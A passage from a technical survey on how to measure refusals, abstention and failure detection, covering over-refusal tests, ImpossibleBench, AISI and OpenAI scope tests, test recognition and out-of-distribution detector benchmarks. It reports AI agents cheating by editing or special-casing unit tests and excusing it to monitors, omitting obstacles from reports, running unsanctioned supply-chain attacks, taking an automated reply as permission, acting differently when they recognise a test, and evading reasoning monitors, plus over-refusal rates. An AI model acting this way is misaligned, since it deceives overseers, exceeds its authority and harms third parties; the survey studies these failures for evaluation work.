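Testers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) used GPT-4o to classify each reply, because a search for stock phrases would overlook refusals worded differently. A polite explanation that steered the user elsewhere counted as a refusal. One model, trained to give a fixed refusal, refused 76.0% of the unsafe questions (a miss rate of 24.0%) and 9.2% of the safe ones (its false-alarm rate). If that false-alarm rate also holds for the safe questions that were paired with unsafe ones, the model got both questions right in between 66.8% and 76.0% of the pairs.

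*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends this design to 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts of twelve types, and marks the words in each prompt that may trigger a refusal. A companion set of longer conversations tests whether a model takes context into account.

A refusal rate applies only to the model version and safeguards tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a biology test of a model that OpenAI released in November 2026. An early variant rarely refused harmful requests when OpenAI's separate filters were switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Variants with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only those would have missed the problem. A 100% refusal rate on harmful requests also doesn't show how often a model refuses harmless ones.

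### Questions without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack a necessary detail, such as how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. Others have false premises, unclear intentions, unknown answers, answers that depend on personal opinion, or answers that may have changed since the model's training.

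For three of the datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues copied answerable mathematics and science questions and removed the text before the final question from each copy. For example, "A train has 12 carriages with 40 seats each. How many seats does it have?" would become "How many seats does it have?" The two versions form a matched pair, although a model could also pass by detecting that the second is unusually short.

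Another language model judged whether each reply abstained, and was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled. The main measure was *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained (one minus the miss rate). Kirichenko and colleagues also measured *precision*, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and found it generally high. But precision depends on how many of the questions are unanswerable. If 90% are, a model that always abstains has a precision of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 100%.

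Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Llama models with 405 billion parameters were hardly better at abstaining than those with 8 billion.

*Reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they are based on. Abstention was 24% lower on average, and it fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning models are strongest. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same on one dataset and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

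Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards definite answers too strongly. They found some support for this in Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The model abstained less often after the stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

The model often expressed doubt in its reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but don't indicate this in their answers. In such cases the model has the information that separates x from y but doesn't use it correctly. Instructions that described when to abstain made models abstain more often, without much loss of precision. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

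#### Removing the correct option

Multiple-choice exams allow a simpler change. Testers can replace the correct option in a medical question with "none of the other answers" and leave the rest of the question unchanged. A doctor who knows why each remaining treatment is wrong can still answer, but a model that picks whichever treatment usually goes with the symptoms will choose a wrong one. Kirichenko and colleagues mention questions with a missing correct answer among the earlier kinds of abstention test.

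Choosing "none of the other answers" meets the strong form of alternative-sensitivity, because the model has to report that the right treatment isn't there.

This test needs two controls. Testers should add "none of the other answers" to the original questions as a wrong option, so that a model that always chooses it fails. They should also include questions where it is the right answer and the other options are absurd. If a model still doesn't choose it, the model may be avoiding the phrase itself, in which case its errors on the medical questions are weak evidence about its medical reasoning.

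### Tasks made impossible by a contradiction

Programmers often describe what a program should do and write *unit tests*, short programs that check its results. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes the two contradict each other. For example, the description specifies a function that recognises prime numbers, but a unit test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. An agent can pass such a test only by violating the description, so Zhong and colleagues count every pass as cheating.

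They built the tasks as follows:

1. Take a task from an existing coding benchmark.
2. Have a language model either change one expected result or add a test that contradicts an existing one.
3. Run the new tests on the original solution and on the unchanged program, and discard the task if either passes.
4. Tell the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is flawed.

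Step 3 applied only to the larger tasks, which involve repairing real software with many files. The 349 larger tasks and 103 smaller ones each had both kinds of contradiction. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the larger tasks when one expected result was wrong and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On the smaller tasks with one wrong result, it cheated on only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote programs that detected a particular test and returned the expected result, or that returned different results for the same input on successive calls.

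A failed attempt doesn't show that an agent noticed the contradiction, since an agent that can't program would also fail. A cheating rate of zero therefore meets only the weak form of alternative-sensitivity. In another experiment, agents could stop and flag the task for a person. Cheating on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, but the option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Performance on the original tasks dropped only slightly, which suggests that the agents seldom flagged a task without reason.

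How often the models cheated also depended on the prompt. On the smaller tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one, while o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On the larger tasks, a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate only from 54% to 66%. These results fit Melchior's point that the capacity to discriminate is relative to a method, since the method here includes the prompt.

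Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but made the agents worse at the original tasks. Zhong and colleagues also used language models to look for cheating in the records of successful runs. These monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on the smaller tasks but only 42–65% on the larger ones, partly because agents gave plausible excuses, such as keeping the program compatible with older versions.

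Newer models still break rules to finish a task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber skills. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, five models cheated at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4). Unlike the tasks in ImpossibleBench, these had legitimate solutions, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable.

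A related failure is to leave known obstacles out of the report on a task. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its two GPT-6.2 models were more likely to do this than GPT-6 Astra. Someone who reads only such a report can't tell whether the task went as planned.

### Agents and the limits of their permission

For an agent, y can be a task that is permitted up to a certain point. In a *scope test*, the agent receives a goal and a boundary, and the testers check whether it crosses the boundary when the goal is hard to reach. They have to state the boundary precisely. OpenAI describes an AISI test whose prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and some systems that they couldn't. The agents also had live internet access to download tools. AISI intended them to attack only the simulated networks, but several acted against real targets.

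In September 2026, AISI published a scope test run entirely in simulation. The agents had to solve a security challenge with a specified target, and AISI recorded whether they attacked outside software projects instead. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this activity.

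OpenAI's own tests ranked the two newer models in the opposite order. In one test with difficult or impossible tasks, Sol exceeded its scope 48% of the time and Astra never did (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet*, 2026). OpenAI also counted both models' serious violations in simulated versions of its staff's coding work, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports the counts.

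| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: runs that exceeded the scope of a difficult or impossible task | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI: serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| AISI: runs with a complete attack on an out-of-scope project | 6.3% | 29.2% |

These results are compatible because each test had a different boundary and different incentives to cross it. A model can stay within one boundary and cross another, just as a network can distinguish runways from fields but not from taxiways. Anyone claiming that a model "stays within its scope" therefore needs to name the boundary.

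AISI's choice of scenarios also affects the comparison. According to its paper, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), a language model wrote 100 scenarios, and one of the two sets used for the main results was the ten in which GPT-6 most often acted out of scope. The attack rate on those ten would overstate how often Astra attacks across all 100, and would make Astra look worse than Sol even if the two models were equally prone to attack, but in different scenarios.

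Unclear wording can't explain all the attacks. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack when AISI gave it stricter instructions that limited the scope to a list of local systems. Astra often asked for permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The requests suggest that Astra had detected that the attack might not be allowed. If so, the fault was in how it responded.

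Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. GPT-5.5's rate of zero could mean that it respected the boundary or lacked the skill to complete an attack. Scoring an attack by stages helps to tell which, because an agent that tried and failed would still be recorded in the earlier stages. In AISI's later study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), models typically moved through five stages, from investigating an outside project to trying to deliver malicious code to it.

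All the rates in the table are miss rates. To measure false alarms, testers could keep the scenario and add written permission from the owner of the outside project. An agent that still declined would be reacting to the kind of action and ignoring whether it was allowed.

In the same month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of a failure of this kind. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* also links the decision to this kind of behaviour. The decision shows that scope tests can affect a release, but it does not replace a published miss rate.

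### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in use. Let q be the share of test runs in which it does so, and let its miss rate be m₁ in those runs and m₂ in the others. Then

measured miss rate = q·m₁ + (1 − q)·m₂.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of the runs as tests and never leaves its scope in those, but leaves it in 10% of the others. The measured miss rate is then 2%, but the rate in real work, where nothing looks like a test, could be 10%. If the model recognised every run as a test, the results would give no information about m₂.

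Conversely, a model might attack a simulated target more readily because it believes nobody can be harmed. AISI named recognition of the simulation as the main limitation of its September results, so the 29.2% figure may be too high or too low for real use.

Counting false alarms only partly shows whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. If recognising the test makes the model more cautious about everything, testers will see it refuse more of the tasks it should accept. But if the model becomes more cautious only about tasks it should refuse, it will appear to tell the two apart well in the test and may not do so in use. Signs of a test then act like a spurious feature, because the model's correct response depends on them.

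Recognition of tests seems to be increasing. OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi, who adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without saying so. Counting only the runs in which a model mentions a test in its written reasoning will therefore underestimate q. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which makes written reasoning less dependable as evidence.

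It is hard to remove every clue about where an agent is running. In April 2026, AISI described running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment as an experiment. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This shows how much an agent can find out about its surroundings, but not that it would behave differently as a result.

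Evaluators try to make tests look more like ordinary use. AISI adapted Petri, a tool in which one language model simulates the environment of another, to imitate coding and security work more closely in its September test. In the later study, each run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, because agents often work from such summaries when a task involves more text than they can handle at once.

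OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding work goes further in this direction, since the tasks come from real use. But y is rare in ordinary work. Astra's 34 flags amount to 0.06% of the tasks, so nearly all the tasks test only whether the model does permitted work properly. Realistic tasks and frequent temptations are hard to combine, because an unusual number of temptations is a sign of a test.

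Testers can also measure the effect by running the same scenario with and without obvious signs of a test. If the model leaves its scope more often when the signs are absent, the original test underestimated the rate. If the two rates are equal, either the signs don't matter or the model recognised both versions as tests.

### Robots that carry out the wrong instruction

A robot told to lift the red block may lift the blue one instead, with no fault in its movements. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for this kind of failure. The detector takes an instruction and a series of camera images, and outputs whether the robot followed the instruction. Here x is a recording that matches the instruction, and y is a recording of the robot competently carrying out a different instruction.

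Grislain and colleagues created the y cases by taking recordings of successful runs and changing the instruction to another of the same type, for example from "lift the red block" to "lift the blue block". This required no image editing, so the detector couldn't rely on traces of it.

I-FailSense starts from a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, which the researchers first trained to judge recordings. They then attached three small classifiers to different layers of the model. The final judgment is a vote among the classifiers and the model, with the model's vote counted twice. On simulated recordings, adding the classifiers raised accuracy from 85.7% to 90.6%.

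The table compares I-FailSense with two general models not trained for the task. The miss and false-alarm rates follow from the published precision and recall. The simulated results use one camera view, and the real-world results use two.

| Detector | Recordings | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FailSense | simulated | 90.6% | 13.4% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | simulated | 68.0% | 58.8% | 7.5% |
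| GPT-4o | simulated | 57.6% | 6.2% | 75.5% |
| I-FailSense | real | 74.3% | 21.0% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | real | 75.4% | 9.4% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4o | real | 58.0% | 5.1% | 79.0% |

GPT-4o had the lowest miss rates, but only because it rejected most recordings, including more than three-quarters of the successful ones. Qwen2.5-VL accepted most of the wrong movements in simulation but caught over 90% of those in real recordings, so its simulation results would have been a poor predictor of its performance on a real robot. On real recordings, it was slightly more accurate overall than I-FailSense, although I-FailSense raised fewer false alarms.

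The real-world result for I-FailSense depended on training the small classifiers with real recordings. When Grislain and colleagues trained them only on simulated recordings, accuracy on real ones was 62.0%. The detector missed 8.0% of failures but rejected 68.1% of successful runs.

They also tested I-FailSense on 400 failures from another simulator, most of which were control errors, such as dropping an object. It detected 89% of them, compared with 70% for the best earlier system, which was designed for that kind of data. But this set contained no successful runs, so a detector that always reported failure would have scored 100%. Such a test needs successful runs because a detector can catch more failures in a new setting just by rejecting more runs of every kind, as the high false-alarm rate on real recordings shows.

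## Benchmarks of out-of-distribution detectors

I-FailSense learned from recordings of the failures it had to catch, but engineers often have no such examples. They can instead add a detector that needs only a trained network and some examples of the intended condition, x. Researchers have published dozens of these detectors and compare them by how well they separate images of x from images of other things.

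### How a detector scores an image

A classifier represents an image as a list of numbers, h, called its *features*. From these it computes one number per class, called a *logit*. If the logits are z₁ to z_K, the network gives class c the probability

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k).

Three common scores use these quantities:

- *Maximum softmax probability* (MSP) is the largest p_c. A low value is suspect.
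- *Energy* is −log Σ_k exp(z_k). A high value is suspect.
- *Mahalanobis distance*, in its squared form, is the smallest value over all classes of (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c). Here μ_c is the average feature list of class c in training, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how features vary within a class. A large value is suspect.

Suppose a landing network has the classes "runway", "field" and "water", and its logits for one picture are 5, 1 and 0. The MSP is 97.6% and the energy is −5.02. For a second picture with logits 10, 6 and 5, the MSP is again 97.6%, but the energy is −10.02. The first picture is therefore more suspect than the second by energy, but not by MSP.

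The Mahalanobis distance counts a deviation more heavily in directions where the class varies little. If the features of runways have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a picture 2 units from the mean in the first direction scores 4, while one only 0.5 units from the mean in the second scores 25.

Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025) propose a different score in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*. It measures how far an image's features would have to move before the network gave a different label:

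1. For each class other than the predicted one, find a nearby point in feature space that the network assigns to that class. The simplest version uses the nearest training example.
2. Average the distances to these points.
3. Divide by the distance between the image's features and the average of the training set.

A low score is suspect because unfamiliar images tend to lie closer to the boundaries between classes. The nearby examples can also help people interpret an alarm. In one case, a network trained only on the digits 0 to 5 labelled an 8 as a 3, but the examples showed it was closer to the 2s. However, a detector using this score would accept a taxiway whose features lie deep among those of runways, because it would be far from every boundary.

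### From a score to an alarm

Engineers usually set a detector's threshold so that it accepts 95% of x images, since this requires no examples of the failure condition, y. They then report the share of y images that the detector also accepts. Researchers call this figure FPR95 because they count an accepted y image as a false positive. In the terms used here, it is the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

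In 10,000 approaches, 10 of them towards a taxiway, this threshold gives about 500 false alarms. If the miss rate is 65%, the detector catches three or four of the 10 taxiway approaches, and only about one alarm in 144 is correct. A stricter threshold would catch more taxiway approaches but raise more false alarms.

The AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but averaging it over several test sets can mislead. Pooling the sets gives the average of their separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of images in each. If ten sets are equally large, and nine have an AUROC of 0.99 and one has 0.50, the average is 0.94. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), which describes a widely used collection of tests, notes that most earlier test sets were far-OOD, so older averages mainly reflect the easier cases.

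Stoica and colleagues tested a network that recognises 200 classes from ImageNet. The SSB-hard test set contains classes closely related to those in ImageNet, and the other three sets are far out-of-distribution (far-OOD).

| Test set | AUROC, counterfactual distance | AUROC, MSP | Miss rate, counterfactual distance | Miss rate, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 0.806 | 0.803 | 73.6% | 66.1% |
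| iNaturalist | 0.963 | 0.901 | 23.6% | 35.4% |
| Textures | 0.937 | 0.884 | 35.5% | 44.4% |
| OpenImage-O | 0.996 | 0.892 | 1.6% | 35.2% |
| Average | 0.926 | 0.870 | 33.6% | 45.3% |

Counterfactual distance is clearly better on average, but on the nearest set its AUROC is almost the same as MSP's, and it misses more images at the usual threshold. The first row is therefore the relevant one for an engineer worried about taxiways.

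### Current results on near and far cases

The first version of the collection, *OpenOOD* (2022), counts a set as far-OOD if its style and classes both differ. Near-OOD sets can be much harder than far-OOD ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports that a detector for CIFAR-10's ten classes scored 1.000 on handwritten digits (far-OOD) and 0.918 on CIFAR-100 (near-OOD), with miss rates of 0.0% and 37.3%, respectively.

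In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) ran 18 detectors on OpenOOD v1.5, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as x. The table gives some of the AUROCs for three networks, with near-OOD first and far-OOD second.

| Detector | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.735 / 0.860 | 0.760 / 0.852 | 0.768 / 0.863 |
| Energy | 0.624 / 0.790 | 0.759 / 0.895 | 0.732 / 0.813 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.790 / 0.927 | 0.554 / 0.741 | 0.752 / 0.915 |
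| Mahalanobis++ | 0.799 / 0.933 | 0.747 / 0.951 | 0.789 / 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.532 / 0.516 | 0.782 / 0.957 | 0.465 / 0.446 |

Mahalanobis++ scales every feature vector to the same length before computing the Mahalanobis distance. ASH removes or rescales some features before computing a score like energy. ASH was the best of the 18 detectors on ResNet-50, for both near and far cases, but worse than chance on Swin-T. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance was the worst on ResNet-50 and among the best on ViT-B/16. A good benchmark result therefore applies only to that combination of detector and network, and engineers who replace the network need to test the detector again.

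Shin and Kim also developed a score that engineers add, at half weight, to an existing detector's score. It measures the Mahalanobis distance only along the 16 directions that the predicted class uses most. Adding it improved the near-OOD AUROC of all 18 detectors on all seven networks they tried. But on the three networks in the table, no combination exceeded an AUROC of 0.82, and all of them missed at least 60% of near-OOD images at a 5% false-alarm rate.

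#### Images from the same source

Most benchmarks take their examples of the intended conditions and of the similar conditions from different collections, so a detector may react to a difference in camera or style and overlook the difference in content. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* by looking for mistakes within ImageNet. An earlier project had found 2,597 validation images that its reviewers could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each image, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They concluded that 655 images showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". Another 962 belonged to one of the classes, and the annotators left out the remaining 980 as ambiguous.

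Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detectors on each of eight classifiers. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best combination missed 64.4% of the 655 images in the new set. With one classifier, EVA02-L, the best detector for each set missed only 1.2% of a set of plant photographs, 5.8% of OpenImage-O and 16.9% of NINCO, a hand-checked near-OOD set, but 65.0% of the new set. These figures are optimistic because nobody could know which detector would do best on a set before seeing its images. The small number of images adds at most about four points of uncertainty either way. The set is hard by design, though, since every image in it had already misled a person.

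Detection improved greatly when the system had names for the alternatives. Rozumnyi and colleagues used models that compare pictures with text, and scored each picture by how much of its total similarity fell on the names of ImageNet classes and how much on a list of other names. With the model SigLIP2-g, the miss rate was:

- 71.8% with the best detector that used only the ImageNet names.
- 51.3% with a list of about 20 lookalikes per class, written by a language model.
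- 6.0% with the true names of the things in the 655 pictures.

SigLIP2-g therefore represented most of the differences, but the detector could not use them until it had the names of the alternatives. The last figure is a best case, because the list contained every correct name and no irrelevant ones. It still suggests that a list of specific hazards, such as "taxiway" and "closed runway", may help more than another general score.

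#### When the network has already seen the test

A near-OOD score can also be too high because the class used as OOD was in the training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes testers who relabel a class as "OOD" after the network has trained on it. The score may then reflect this leak rather than the quality of the detector.

Pretraining can have a similar effect. Many networks train on the larger ImageNet-21K before they specialise in the usual 1,000 classes. The test set ImageNet-OOD also takes its pictures from ImageNet-21K. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks with this pretraining had a much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD than others of similar accuracy. A high score from such a network is useful evidence about the classes in that test set, but weak evidence about classes the network has never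 seen.

### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that the whole approach is mistaken because the scores don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature-based scores measure whether the input's features are unusual, and logit-based scores measure whether the network is uncertain which known label fits. Training a network only to separate a few classes doesn't require it to learn what separates those classes from everything else.

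In one experiment, a network trained on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy. When it was also shown dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the three known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network had needed only the features that distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks, and dogs share many of these. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs "truck" about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

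#### Features that overlap or don't matter

To see whether such failures also occur in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained an *oracle* on the features of each of four ImageNet classifiers. Each oracle was a linear classifier that learned from examples of both x and y, which a real detector wouldn't have. On new examples from the same sets, the oracles still could not fully separate ImageNet from the harder y sets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, it exceeded 5% even for a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data.

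The Mahalanobis distance did worse than the oracle, partly because it uses many features unrelated to the difference between x and y. Li and colleagues used both kinds of image to find the directions in which the features vary most, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best result. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average.

But for one network, keeping the 32 directions that suited ImageNet-OOD made the detector much worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist. Engineers who have pictures of taxiways can therefore choose the right features for taxiways, but that choice may weaken the detector against conditions nobody has thought of.

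#### Uncertainty about the label

Scores based on logits fail in two ways. First, some familiar images are ambiguous, such as a photograph that shows objects from several classes. The network rightly has low confidence in any one label, so the detector treats the image as foreign. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Second, the network can have high confidence on a foreign image, so the detector misses it. On pictures of striped textures, every logit-based score they tried did about as well as chance.

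The same pattern appears in text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another answered 96.3% of its own test correctly. Li and colleagues then gave it sentence pairs based on image captions, and at a 5% false-alarm rate the detectors missed at least 95% of them. But these pairs pose the same task in another style, so the model could still have judged many of them correctly.

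#### Attempted repairs

Li and colleagues tested several common remedies and found a limit to each:

- *Combining features and logits* helped on Textures but gave no consistent advantage on other sets.
- *Outlier exposure* trains the network to be unsure about a chosen set of foreign images. It improved detection of most new classes, but accuracy on familiar classes in altered pictures fell by over 10%.
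- *An extra class for everything else* worked only for things similar to its training examples. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines as x, and cups and skyscrapers as "other", put bottles and cans in "other" but not hamsters and mice.
- *Ensembles and Bayesian methods* estimate how unsure the network is because its data are limited. This uncertainty shrinks as engineers collect more x images, even if y remains just as likely.
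- *Generative models* estimate how probable an input is under the distribution of x, but a better estimate can make a worse detector.

A small calculation explains the last result. Suppose x values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and y values follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A model with the exact curve for x flags values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 0.855. A model that wrongly centres x far below 0 flags any high value, and its AUROC is 0.921. It does better only because y values tend to be higher than x values. If y were centred on −2 instead, its AUROC would be 0.079.

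### How far the argument reaches

The oracle's error is not irreducible, because the oracle is linear. Suppose each image has a single feature, which lies between −1 and 1 for x and is either −3 or 3 for y, equally often. A linear classifier can only rank images by the feature's value, so its AUROC is 0.5. A detector that measures the feature's distance from 0 separates x from y perfectly. The Mahalanobis distance, which Li and colleagues compare with the oracle, is also nonlinear, so its error could be lower than the oracle's.

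The plotted overlap between cats and dogs is similarly incomplete evidence. Li and colleagues plotted only two dimensions of the features, and sets of points that overlap in two dimensions can be separate in a third. A fairer test would train flexible nonlinear classifiers on both kinds of image. If they also failed, overlap would be more likely, though only identical features for x and y would prove that no detector could succeed.

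A benchmark from chemistry suggests that nonlinear classifiers don't always outperform linear ones. *MOOD* (2026) tests models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, linear classifiers trained on labelled examples had an average AUROC of 0.543, and small neural networks had 0.542. This is weak evidence about images, but it shows that replacing the linear oracle with a nonlinear one won't necessarily close the gap.

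The rest of Li and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on the oracle. The detector failed on dogs whatever the cause, and the best choice of features still varied with y. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' theorem that no detector can work for every pair of distributions.

Detectors work when the two distributions are well separated. EVA02-L missed only 1.2% of the plant photographs, and a landing camera may well produce images at least that different from a runway, such as when its lens is blocked or the image is corrupted. A detector that catches those images is useful, but catching them is not evidence that it would also catch a taxiway.

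Li and colleagues recommend that engineers first decide whether they want a network to handle a changed input or to flag it. A hospital with a new scanner probably wants correct diagnoses, and outlier exposure could work against that. To flag new classes, engineers can add an "anything else" class, which can help if they have representative examples. They often won't in fields such as autonomous driving. Pretraining on many classes usually helps too. In the longer term, Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. They don't present such a method, and any estimate would need assumptions about what the other distribution contains.

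### Foreign inputs, wrong outputs and unanswerable queries

An alarm can target three things: a *foreign input*, which is out-of-distribution; a *wrong output*, which is an error by this particular network; or an *unanswerable query*, whose answer does not follow from the available information. The table applies these categories to the landing camera.

| Image and response | Foreign input | Wrong output | Unanswerable query |
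|---|---|---|---|
| Runway in unfamiliar snow, reported as "runway" | yes | no | no |
| Taxiway like those in training, reported as "runway" | no | yes | no |
| Strip completely hidden by familiar fog, reported as "runway" | no | possibly | yes |
| Closed runway with an unfamiliar cross, reported as "runway" | yes | yes | no |

A detector that perfectly separated foreign images from training-like ones would have an AUROC of 1 on a benchmark comparing the two, but it would still accept the familiar taxiway.

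#### Scoring by the errors caught

Guérin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that engineers should judge detectors by the errors they catch, because good results on foreign inputs can give a false impression of safety. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*, Jaeger and colleagues (2023) compared methods by this standard over several kinds of shift and found that simple softmax confidence (MSP) was the best overall. Li and colleagues criticize MSP because uncertainty about the label is a poor sign that an input is foreign, but it can still be a reasonable sign that the output is wrong.

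*MOOD* also found different results for the two targets. In its main comparison, every detector trained without labelled foreign examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance, yet some of their scores helped to decide which predictions to discard. The best score closed 37% of the gap between discarding predictions at random and discarding them with perfect knowledge of which are bad. For example, if random discarding left an average error of 10 and perfect discarding left 5, the best score would leave 8.15.

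A detector can have high accuracy and catch most errors overall, yet still miss a rare condition where the system fails. Engineers therefore still need a separate miss rate for each such condition they can name.

#### When distance and answerability come apart

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) constructed a case where distant queries are often the answerable ones. The task was to predict sin(r²), where r is a point's distance from the origin of a plane. The 1,200 training points had r between 1 and 2.2, so r² ran from 1 to 4.84. The test queries had r between 2.2 and 4.

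A sine wave repeats every 2π, or about 6.28. At r = 2.8, r² is 7.84, and subtracting 6.28 gives 1.56, which lies within the training range. The training data and the repetition therefore determine the answer. At r = 2.3, r² is 5.29, which lies in a part of the wave that the training data don't cover, so the answer remains open even though this query is closer to the training range. Overall, the data and the repetition determined the answers to 56.3% of the queries.

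Rocha and colleagues' program searched through possible formulas, found the correct one from the training data, and answered these queries almost exactly. A detector based on the distance to the nearest training point abstained on all the distant queries, including the 56.3%. It also ranked the two groups backwards, because the answerable queries were farther from the training data on average. Distance predicted which queries were unanswerable with an AUROC of 0.31, well below chance, and disagreement among six neural networks gave 0.33.

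They describe the abstentions on the 56.3% as false, which is correct if the detector is meant to flag unanswerable queries. But the six networks had an average error of 4.43 on these queries, even though the true answers all lie between −1 and 1. A detector guarding those networks would have been right to reject every one. Rejecting these queries is therefore a mistake only if the system being guarded has found the formula.

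The example is artificial, and it depends on the formula remaining true beyond the training range. If the wave changed shape at r = 2.5, the program would give wrong answers with high confidence, while the distance detector would still raise an alarm. To overrule such an alarm, engineers therefore need evidence that the formula still holds, such as a physical law or measurements from the distant region.

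## Evidence from inside the network

Most of the detectors in the previous section take a network's features as input, not the photograph. If the network computes the same features for a taxiway as for a runway, these detectors cannot tell the two apart, and the network's output will be the same for both. Engineers can check for this problem by examining the features directly.

### A limit on every later step

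Runways produce one distribution of representations and taxiways produce another. The *total variation distance* between the two, TV, is the largest gap in probability over any set A of representations:

TV = max over A of |P(A | x) − P(A | y)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Suppose a detector reads only the representation and accepts everything in A as x. Its false-alarm rate is f = 1 − P(A | x) and its miss rate is m = P(A | y), so

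m + f = 1 − [P(A | x) − P(A | y)] ≥ 1 − TV.

If the total variation distance (TV) is 0.3, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least 70%, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate must miss at least 65% of y cases. The same limit applies to the network's own output. It holds even if the photographs themselves don't overlap at all, because the later steps don't receive the photographs.

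For example, suppose a network reduces every picture to one of three values.

| Value | Share of runways | Share of taxiways |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 20% |
| Medium | 40% | 40% |
| High | 10% | 40% |

TV is 0.3, because "low" is 30 points more common among runways and no set of values has a larger gap. A detector that rejects only "high" has a false-alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 60%, which meets the limit exactly. To bring false alarms down to 5%, it would have to accept half of the "high" pictures, which would raise its miss rate to 80%. The real trade-off can be worse than the minimum set by the limit, as it is at 5%.

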